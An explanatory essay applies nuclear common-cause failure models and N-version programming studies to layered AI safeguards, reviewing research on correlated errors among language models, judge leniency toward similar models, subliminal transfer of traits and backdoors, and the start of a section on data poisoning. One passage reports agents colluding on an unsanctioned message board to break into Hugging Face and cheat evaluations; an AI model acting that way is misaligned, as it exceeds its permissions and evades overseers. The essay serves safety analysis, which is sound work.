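Some plant owners objected that the ordinary alphas mix all causes together. If a flood disabled a pump, they argued, the assessment shouldn't include the chance that a design error would disable the next one. The causal alpha-factor model addresses this by calculating separate alphas for each of five groups of causes: component (such as wear), design, environment, human and other. For cause i,

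αₖ,ᵢ = nₖ,ᵢ / nᵢ

where nₖ,ᵢ is the number of events from that cause that failed exactly k components, and nᵢ is the number of all failure events from that cause. The ordinary alpha is the average of the causal ones, weighted by how many of the failure events each cause produced.

For the motor-driven pumps, α₂ is 1.07 per cent overall, but 1.52 per cent for design causes, 1.94 per cent for human causes and 3.47 per cent for environmental causes. The other two of the five causes must therefore be below the average. Environmental causes such as debris, heat and smoke reach several machines in one place, while a worn part usually affects only its own pump. Ma and colleagues found that, across different components, the environmental α₂ ranged from about the ordinary value to 16 times that value.

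An earlier version of the idea, O'Connor and Mosleh's partial alpha-factor model, shows how a designer could use such figures. In their illustration, which uses invented data, maintenance accounts for 35 per cent of pump failures, and 3 per cent of those spread to a second pump. The environment accounts for 50 per cent, of which 5.7 per cent spread, and installation procedures account for the other 15 per cent, of which 0.7 per cent spread. Two pumps that share all three coupling factors have an α₂ of 4 per cent. If they share only the installation procedure, their α₂ is 0.15 × 0.007, or about 0.1 per cent. Giving the pumps separate locations and maintenance teams therefore removes about 97 per cent of the shared failures in the model.

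The calculation depends on knowing how often each cause spreads, but the NRC does not generally recommend causal alphas for its assessments. The cause groups in the database often don't match the mistakes that inspectors are evaluating, and data for one cause combine very different machines. According to the NRC's handbook, a more basic problem is that the records contain only causes that have already produced failures. A design flaw that would disable every unit but has rarely occurred can have a low causal alpha because the data contain so few examples of it.

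### Estimates from one, two or three events

Splitting the record by cause also leaves fewer events in each group, and the total is already shrinking. The database recorded only 57 common-cause events between 2012 and 2020, across every kind of pump, valve, generator and breaker. Ma and colleagues warn that estimation will become increasingly difficult and that engineers may need a new method.

Published estimates of common-cause failure can rest on very few events, as Degonish's figures for diesel generators show. The 2006–2020 data contain one common-cause event in which generators failed to start, two in which they failed to take up their load, and three in which they failed to keep running, alongside 145 to 178 independent failures in each category. For failures to start, one common-cause event among about 146 gives an α₂ of 0.7 per cent. A second event would have roughly doubled that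 estimate, and no events would have made it zero.

To avoid such jumps, analysts combine the count with a prior, an estimate based on failures of many types of equipment. For pairs, this prior is equivalent to 0.47 shared events among 22.9 failures. Adding it to the record for failures to start gives 1.47 shared events among 169 failures, so α₂ is 0.9 per cent.

The prior matters more where there are fewer recorded events. Both failures to take up load were partial events in groups of four. Analysts converted them to the equivalent for a pair, which came to only 0.17 of a shared event. The estimate of α₂ is 0.1 per cent from the record alone and 0.3 per cent with the prior. Almost three-quarters of the shared events behind the second figure come from the prior, and so largely from other kinds of equipment. This is a sensible way to handle sparse data, but the estimate's accuracy depends on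 how closely diesel generators resemble that other equipment.

A prior based on past events cannot include a cause that has never occurred. NRC's *Procedures* acknowledges that rare events with severe consequences may be missing from the data.

### What the models need, and why software is hard

The models work best when engineers have many years of event counts from similar components in a population that changes slowly. The ratio models also assume that a shared fraction measured at some plants applies to others.

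The similarity requirement already causes trouble for physical equipment. NRC analysts generally group components only if they use the same failure rate for all of them, so they separate ordinary emergency generators from the extra generators that some plants keep for a total blackout. The handbook notes that this can understate the risk, because both kinds may share a maintenance crew or a location. In 1998, at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, seals called pump packing failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, which had different power sources but similar parts. The handbook recommends against modelling such failures explicitly, because the data are too limited to estimate them.

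The records contain even less information about software. In fiscal year 2024 the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating experience could support estimates for digital control systems. Ma and colleagues separate two problems that people often confuse. In the first, redundant copies of the software fail together, which is a common-cause failure in the usual sense. In the second, a single digital fault disables several pieces of equipment, and analysts should represent that link explicitly in the plant model. The study was still under way in July 2026 and had not yet produced estimates.

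Even good data on plant software would not transfer easily to AI safeguards. Pumps wear out at different times, so most of their failures are separate. Identical copies of a deterministic program make the same errors on the same input, so β is 1 and extra copies add no protection against those errors. Different AI safeguards should fall somewhere between this case and independence, but the alphas for pumps don't determine where. Replacing the base model behind a filter also creates, in effect, a new component, and the old one's failure data may no longer apply.

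Software has an advantage over pumps because a developer can run every safeguard on the same test cases and record which ones miss each case. The developer then knows the number of trials, which plant databases lack, and can estimate the probabilities of single, pair and triple failures directly. The safeguards don't need equal miss rates if the developer keeps a separate count for each combination.

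The test cases still have to resemble the threats that will arrive, and there must be enough of them. If three safeguards all miss the same 2 threats in every 10,000, a test of 10,000 representative cases will contain two joint misses on average, too few for a precise estimate. To support a claim that the joint miss rate is below one in a million with 95 per cent confidence, the developer would need about three million such cases without a joint miss.

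## Uneven difficulty and uncertain failure rates

Safeguards can miss the same threats even if they share no component, supplier or triggering event, because some threats are harder to catch than others. The nuclear models instead attribute a joint failure to a cause that strikes several components. The analyst's estimate can introduce a different kind of dependence. If the analyst uses one uncertain figure for the miss rates of several safeguards, an error in that figure affects the estimates for all of them.

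### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers met the first problem when they tried to copy hardware redundancy. A second copy of a program repeats every mistake in the first, so they proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from the same specification and a voter takes the majority answer. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the first proposal to 1978 and reports new interest now that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

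The method depends on separate teams making separate mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of that assumption. Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, from one specification for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 results for a case differed from those of a trusted reference program.

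The programs were reliable on their own. Six never failed, the worst succeeded on 99 per cent of cases, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently at their separate rates. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, when fewer than one would be expected. Eight programs failed together on two cases.

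By these counts, if an engineer stacked three randomly chosen programs from the 27 as safeguards, all three would fail together on an average of 1.1 cases in a million. Multiplying their individual failure rates gives an average of about 1.6 in ten billion, which is 7,000 times too low. A majority vote of three fails about 37 times in a million, compared with 702 for the average single program. Voting therefore reduces failures by a factor of 19, but it would reduce them by a factor of about 640 if the programs failed independently.

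Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which they found in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. This second mistake made one program fail 231 times and another fail 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Knight and Leveson blamed neither mistake on the specification. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

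### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had measured a casual programming process. They objected that the students did not have to follow a development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small. They also cited their own experiment, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

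In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test whether programs fail independently. A voter compares outputs, so it matters whether programs fail on the same input, whatever the reason. In their experiment, many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. The UCLA team had run only 1,000 cases and published no failure rates. Its specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

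The critics were right that one small problem and a group of students can't establish how often versions of professional software fail together. Knight and Leveson had themselves said that their result might not extend to other programs. But nobody in the dispute produced data showing independent failures, and a larger project found the same dependence. NASA's *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* tested 20 versions of a program, written by programmers at four universities, on 921,000 cases. According to Knight and Leveson, the researchers included one of their critics and also rejected independence. A majority vote of three versions failed about 2 times in 10,000, compared with 60 in 10,000 for the average version.

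*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), a review for Britain's defence laboratory, describes a later study by van der Meulen and Revilla of more than 36,000 programs from a programming website. The study found that using several versions helps less as the individual versions become more reliable. Ashmore and colleagues point out that students or hobbyists wrote the programs in all these studies, so the size of the effect in aircraft software is still unknown. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on AI models that write, defend and test software, cites two 2026 preprints that repeated the experiment with coding agents and found substantial common-mode failure.

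### Why uneven difficulty breaks multiplication

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained mathematically why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. They imagined a population of programmers who could all have written the program. Each input has a difficulty θ, the share of that population whose programs would fail on it. The difficulty function gives θ for every input. The result follows in four steps:

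- A program by a randomly chosen programmer fails on a given input with probability θ. Averaged over all the inputs that arise in use, its failure rate is p = E[θ], where E means the average.
- Two programmers chosen separately both fail on that input with probability θ × θ. Nothing connects their mistakes once the input is fixed.
- The rate at which the two programs fail together is the average of this over all inputs, E[θ²].
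- The average of a square is at least the square of the average, and the difference is the variance: E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Multiplying the two failure rates gives only (E[θ])², which leaves out the variance of θ. The product is correct only if every input that arises in use is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36, or 0.26 instead of 0.25. Neither coin affects the other, but if one lands tails, the second condition is more likely, and so the other coin is more likely to land tails too.

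For safeguards, θ is the probability that a safeguard of a given kind misses a particular threat, and the joint miss rate of n safeguards is E[θⁿ]. Suppose that 2 per cent of threats are hard, and that each safeguard misses a hard threat half the time and never misses an easy one. Each safeguard's miss rate is then 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 in 100, as in the running example. Two safeguards miss the same threat with probability 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.005, which is 50 times the product of their individual miss rates. Three miss it with probability 0.02 × 0.125, or 0.0025, which is 2,500 times the claimed one in a million. With one threat a year, a catastrophe would occur about once in 400 years.

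The joint rate depends on how concentrated the misses are. Each safeguard in the table below has a miss rate of 1 in 100:

| Difficulty of the threats | Two safeguards miss | All three miss | All three, compared with multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 on every threat | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 time |
| 0.1 on 10% of threats, 0 on the rest | 10 in 10,000 | 100 in 1,000,000 | 100 times |
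| 0.5 on 2% of threats, 0 on the rest | 50 in 10,000 | 2,500 in 1,000,000 | 2,500 times |
| 1 on 1% of threats, 0 on the rest | 100 in 10,000 | 10,000 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 times |

If all the misses fall on a fraction s of the threats, and those threats are equally hard, the joint miss rate of two safeguards is 1/s times the product of their individual miss rates, and that of three is 1/s² times the product. The last row corresponds to identical copies of one program. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose backup guidance unit ran the same software as the active unit and shut down for the same reason just before the active unit did.

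Extra layers still help when no threat is certain to succeed, but much less than they would if the layers failed independently. In the 2 per cent example, each layer after the first halves the risk, so a developer would need 15 layers to bring it down to one in a million, whereas multiplying the failure rates would give three. The floor in Fleming's beta-factor model corresponds to the special case in which a fraction βp of threats have a difficulty of 1.

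Redundancy can fall far short of what independence predicts even when no input is extremely difficult. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, nearly 99 per cent of inputs never cause a failure, and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. A majority vote of five programs reduces it by a factor of about 100, whereas the independence formula predicts a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, not the five that the formula predicts.

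If more than half the programmers would get an input wrong, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. Stacked safeguards don't have this problem when any one of them can stop the threat, because an extra layer can't increase the joint miss rate.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes the average over programs chosen at random. Two particular programs may fail on completely different inputs, as some pairs in the Virginia and Irvine experiment did, or they may fail together more often than average. An engineer with three particular safeguards therefore has to test them on the same cases to learn how often they fail together. The formula also assumes a fixed mix of inputs, but attackers can change the mix. If they learn which threats are hard and raise the hard share from 2 to 20 per cent, 2.5 per cent of threats get past all three safeguards, ten times as many as before.

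### Deliberately different methods

Programmers with the same training tend to find the same inputs hard. One response is to make them work differently, for example by imposing a different programming language or algorithm on each team. Engineers call this forced diversity. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to this case by giving each method its own difficulty function. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the rate at which one program of each kind fails together is

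E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, which happens if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easier for the other. The joint failure rate is then below the product of the individual rates, so the pair does better than it would if failures were independent. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reaches the same conclusion for hardware by extending an earlier model of redundant equipment.

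Suppose that safeguard A misses half of one 2 per cent of threats and safeguard B misses half of a different 2 per cent. Each has a miss rate of 1 in 100. The joint rate depends on how far the two hard groups overlap:

| Share of A's hard threats that are also hard for B | Both miss | Compared with multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 in 10,000 | 50 times |
| One in 10 | 5 in 10,000 | 5 times |
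| One in 50 | 1 in 10,000 | equal |
| None | 0 | better than independent |

The break-even point is one in 50 because B finds 2 per cent of all threats hard. If B also finds 2 per cent of A's hard threats hard, then knowing that a threat is hard for A doesn't help predict whether it is hard for B. To do better than this, B must be better at A's hard threats than at threats in general. Using a different method doesn't guarantee that, but if only 10 per cent of A's hard threats are also hard for B, the joint failure rate is still ten times lower than with complete overlap.

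With forced diversity, the joint failure rate of a mixed pair is never higher than the average of the rates for two safeguards of type A and two of type B, because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative. A developer who can't tell which method is better therefore loses nothing on average by mixing them. But if B is known to be much weaker, two safeguards of type A may be better. For example, if A misses 2 per cent of threats half the time and B always misses those threats, the mixed pair fails on 1 in 100 threats, while two safeguards of type A fail on 1 in 200.

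Van der Meulen and Revilla found some evidence that different methods lead to different mistakes. Programs in different languages were more diverse, and programmers were more likely to get a common type of loop wrong in C than in Pascal. But diversity has costs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them catch mistakes in the requirements. Airbus did use diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340, but the aircraft's certification did not rely on it.

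Ghanem applies the covariance formula to a model that writes code and another that checks it. Ghanem proposes measuring their dependence by dividing the rate at which the checker misses the first model's flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from an independent source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 means the pair does better than independent models would. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured whether models that build, defend and test software all fail together.

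### One uncertain rate used three times

If every threat were equally hard and the three safeguards failed independently, multiplying their true miss rates would be correct, but the analyst doesn't know those rates. When the safeguards are of the same type, the analyst will often estimate one rate from one set of data and use it for all three. If that estimate is too low for one safeguard, it is too low for the others as well.

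Nuclear risk analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. NUREG-1855, the NRC's guidance on handling uncertainty in risk assessments, covers it as part of the uncertainty about a model's parameters. Companion guidance from EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, explains when analysts need to include it.

The usual calculation treats the unknown rate p as a probability distribution, which shows how plausible each value is given the evidence. Suppose a developer tests one safeguard on 49 threats, sees no misses and assumes that two others built the same way have the same rate. A common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, turns this record into a Beta(0.5, 49.5) distribution. Its mean is 0.5/50, or 1 in 100, so the analyst would enter the same figure as in the running example. But the average of p³ is

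E[p³] = (0.5 × 1.5 × 2.5) / (50 × 51 × 52) ≈ 14 in a million

This is about 14 times the product of the three means. For two safeguards, the average of p² is 2.9 times the product.

This happens because cubing magnifies the high values of p. The true rate has an even chance of being below 0.46 per cent, where three safeguards would fail together less than once in ten million threats. It has about a 1 in 12 chance of exceeding 3 per cent, where they would fail together more than 27 times in a million. Rates above 3 per cent contribute about seven-eighths of the average joint failure rate.

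An analyst's uncertainty about the safeguards doesn't make them more dangerous, and the long-run frequency of joint failure will be p³ whatever p turns out to be. But a regulator has to decide whether to accept the stack before anyone knows p. In slides on sampling methods for nuclear risk assessment, Deng (2018) notes that analysts often prefer the mean risk for such decisions. Deng shows that putting the mean of each rate into the formula gives approximately the mean risk only if the analyst ignores the state-of-knowledge correlation.

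The correlation disappears if the developer tests each safeguard on its own data and nothing makes all three estimates err in the same direction. The average of the product of the failure rates then equals the product of their averages. So the 14-fold correction applies to three filters that share one test record, but not to three filters with separate records, even if each record is as short as the shared one.

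### Why the two problems need different remedies

Both problems involve averaging a power of a varying number, but the number varies for different reasons. Difficulty varies from one threat to another, even if the analyst knows every miss rate exactly. An uncertain p has one true value, which the analyst can estimate more accurately with further tests.

Each of the four test records in the table gives a mean miss rate of 1 in 100 under the same starting assumption. The third column is calculated assuming that all threats are equally hard, and the fourth assuming that 2 per cent are hard, as in the earlier example.

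| Threats tested | Misses | All three miss, equal difficulty | All three miss, 2% hard threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0 | 14.1 in 1,000,000 | 2,500 in 1,000,000 |
| 149 | 1 | 3.8 in 1,000,000 | 2,500 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,049 | 10 | 1.3 in 1,000,000 | 2,500 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,049 | 100 | 1.03 in 1,000,000 | 2,500 in 1,000,000 |

A thousand tests nearly eliminate the effect of shared uncertainty, so it is easy to fix at this level of risk. They don't reduce the effect of uneven difficulty, because they only confirm that each safeguard misses 1 in 100 threats on average. Extra tests also correct only the error from a small sample. If the test threats are easier than real ones, and the true miss rates of all three safeguards are three times the measured rates, the joint rate is 27 times the estimate however many such tests the developer runs.

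Multiplying 2,500 by 14 does not correct for both problems. The result, 35,000 in a million, is more than the 10,000 in a million that three such safeguards can miss together at most. In the 2 per cent example, if the uncertainty is about how common hard threats are, the joint miss rate is always a quarter of p. Since it rises in proportion to p and not to its cube, averaging over an uncertain p does not change the 2,500 figure.

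Running all three safeguards on the same cases does reveal uneven difficulty. If the safeguards failed independently, the developer would expect one joint miss for each pair in 10,000 threats, and almost certainly none for all three. In the 2 per cent example, the developer would see about 50 joint misses for each pair and 25 for all three. Joint testing is less useful for very small risk budgets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

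Joint testing only measures the problem, so the developer still has to make the safeguards better at handling the hard threats, or replace one with a safeguard that has difficulty with different threats. Fixing what the tests uncover may not be enough. Knight and Leveson report an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson on eight versions of a program, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They suggest that the people who write the tests are likely to make the same mistakes that programmers commonly make.

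## Shared base models and training data

Eckhardt and Lee showed that independently written programs can still fail on the same inputs. AI safeguards usually have more in common from the start, because few developers train one from scratch. Instead, they fine-tune a base model, which means taking a large network already trained on general text and training it a little further on examples of the task. The filter that screens a user's request, the monitor that reviews an AI agent's actions and the agent itself may all be versions of the same base model.

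Ghanem lists six things that AI components can share: training data, model lineage, training procedure and vendor, tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard that the check applies. Data, lineage and vendor have close counterparts among the coupling factors that nuclear engineers look for in a plant:

| Coupling factor in a plant | Counterpart in AI | What one cause can reach |
|---|---|---|
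| Identical machines | Several copies of one model | Every copy, on the same inputs |
| One design with different fittings | Fine-tunes of one base model | Every version that keeps the base model's error |
| One supplier of parts | Models trained on one teacher model's outputs | Every student that learned the teacher's mistake |
| One manufacturer | One company's preference training | Most of that company's models |
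| The same surroundings | Overlapping text from the web | Models from every company that used the text |

In preference training, people or other models rate a model's answers, and the developer trains it to give answers that rate well.

A developer who buys safeguards from three companies avoids a common manufacturer, but according to Ghanem the safeguards' training data usually still overlap. This is like installing pumps from three makers in the same basement, where one flood could disable them all.

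### Copies of one model

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently, and this might make them partly independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this effect using 2.5 million answers from 15 openly available models to 529 questions asking for a rough numerical estimate. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models.

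A standard formula converts a correlation r into the number of independent estimates that N correlated ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Thirty answers from one model are worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty answers from different models are worth about 1.7. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of a model reduced error by a median of only 1.7 per cent compared with a single copy.

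On any given question, the errors of copies of the same model were almost uncorrelated (between −0.010 and 0.032), as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes. Their errors were correlated overall because some questions misled a model in the same direction nearly every time. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of the copies' answers by 93 per cent but left the shared error unchanged, so the copies agreed more with almost no gain in accuracy.

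Randomness in the answers of copies of a model should help a stack of safeguards more than it helps an average of those answers, since one correct copy is enough to stop a threat. How much it helps depends on how often a copy gets a hard case right by chance. An attacker who can try repeatedly will also benefit from any copy that sometimes gets the case wrong.

Copies can also influence one another. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The agents ran in separate environments but coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly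 to one internal research model. So many agents may have acted alike because they shared a model, but their messages may also explain it. The beta factor leaves out failures that spread between components. OpenAI's report includes independence between security controls among its lessons.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Most stacks will contain different models, so it matters how different those models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, averaged across pairs, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face the average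 was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random.

Some pairs were nearly identical. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two. A buyer who went by company names would have counted them as separate safeguards.

Kim and colleagues ran a regression on the pairs to find which features go with similar errors. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate and a shared architecture added 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, but pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more. Choosing the best model from each of several companies may therefore yield safeguards with rather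 similar errors.

In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. They studied 15 models, compared with Kim and colleagues' 349, and their questions required numerical answers instead of a choice between options, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The 60 per cent figure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both have failed. It is not a beta factor, because it doesn't measure how often they fail together. A filter has only two possible outputs, so two filters that are both wrong about an input always give the same answer, even if their failures are independent.

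Kim and colleagues' hiring experiment comes closer to measuring a joint miss rate. They used 20 models to rate 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings were random and independent, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, would get none. Much of the gap is justified, because models that rank well should all reject an unsuitable applicant. But an applicant whom the models underrate for a shared reason gains little by applying to more firms.

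### A measure that allows for accuracy

Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which removes this effect:

k = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their expected agreement is 82 per cent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions, which is 5.5 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

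Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same answer, and it uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. A value of 0 means the models agree as much as independent models of the same accuracy would.

For safeguards that only answer yes or no, CAPA computed from their final answers alone reduces to error consistency. If the errors counted are misses and both safeguards have the same miss rate, k equals the failure correlation φ. Even a low φ matters when misses are rare. Two safeguards that each miss 1 in 100 threats, with a φ of 0.1, both miss the same threat 1.09 times in 1,000, about 11 times the product of their miss rates.

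Goel and colleagues then applied CAPA to 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Errors were more alike in the more accurate groups. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and models that don't use the usual transformer architecture seemed to follow it too. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Similar post-training may make models' errors more alike, but the comparison can't separate post-training from other differences.

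The same paper has a result that applies more directly to safeguards that review another model's work. Nine models judged whether other models' free-text answers were right or wrong, without access to the correct answer. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. This is partly because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

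One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent against 41). A monitor with this bias would be most lenient towards the model whose errors it is least able to detect. Goel and colleagues established a correlation between similarity and leniency, and they note that proving a cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

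### Forecasts from three companies

Both leaderboard studies include many small or closely related models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested models from three rival companies: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each gave probabilities for 568 yes/no questions, since settled, from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on a question was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

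The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Dropping 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with noise.

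That conclusion goes further than the numbers allow. Each error contains the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster, and this alone produces a correlation. Imagine two forecasters who pick their probabilities entirely at random between 0 and 1, on questions of which half turn out yes. A random forecast has a variance of 1/12 and the outcome has a variance of 1/4, so the correlation between their errors is

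(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two forecasters guessing at random would thus be as correlated as Claude and Gemini. The models forecast much better than random guessing, and their errors may still be related, but a correlation near 0.75 is not by itself evidence of a common bias.

A better sign is that all three models overestimated the probability of yes, on average by 12 points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar preference training and similar architecture as causes, but does not try to separate them. The models' average bias in five subject areas also resembled that of human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared. This would fit the idea that the models absorbed the bias from human text, but five data points are too few to establish it.

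Newer models show the same pattern on a narrower task. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, a 2026 audit of language models as sources of prior estimates, measured their errors in guessing the coefficients of statistical models. The errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.96 over 34 coefficients, partly because both models mixed up a variable's overall association with an outcome and its association when other variables are held fixed.

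Code is a plainer example of models learning the same faults from public text. Ghanem cites an analysis of some 331,000 C programs written by nine leading models. At least 62 per cent were vulnerable to attack, and the models differed only marginally and made broadly the same errors. A model that reviews such code may treat these faults as normal if it learned from the same public programs.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

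Many developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This is called distillation. A developer might also have a large model label the training examples for a small filter. A student can copy its teacher's visible mistakes, and in 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that it can also acquire traits that don't appear in the data. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone, with no mention of the animal. The student sometimes acquired the obsession and could answer with a cat pun when asked for its favourite animal. The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in an open model from the Qwen family.

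Cloud and colleagues attributed this effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In that case, training the student on any of the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's had moved. They mostly failed to produce the effect with unrelated teachers and students.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which parts of the shared history matter. They used small models, mostly with 160 million parameters, that researchers had deliberately trained in several variants. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal exceeded that of every student in a control group, and the median gain in the probability of naming the animal among those students:

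| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same base model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base makes the effect much stronger, but it is not necessary. In rare cases, students gained a lot without one, and the largest gain in the row marked "Neither" was 61 points.

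Tang and colleagues also tested what carries the effect by replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies. In one group of models, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer survived, but in another only 5 to 36 per cent did. Someone reading the lists would have had little chance of noticing anything unusual. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by ordinary training of the full model.

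Student models can also inherit capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off), according to experiments cited in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers trained a chain of models on one another's outputs, and a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly along the chain.

These results matter to safeguard developers because a filter could inherit a flaw from the model it guards if the two share a base model and the filter was trained on the other's outputs. This could happen even after developers removed every visible trace of the flaw from the training data. None of the experiments described here measured such a flaw. The traits they tested were mostly animal preferences, and a tendency to overlook one kind of attack may not transfer as readily.

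### Poisoned documents

The causes so far are accidental, but a shared data source also lets an attacker reach many models from one place. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents that teach a model a chosen behaviour, often one that appears only after a trigger phrase.

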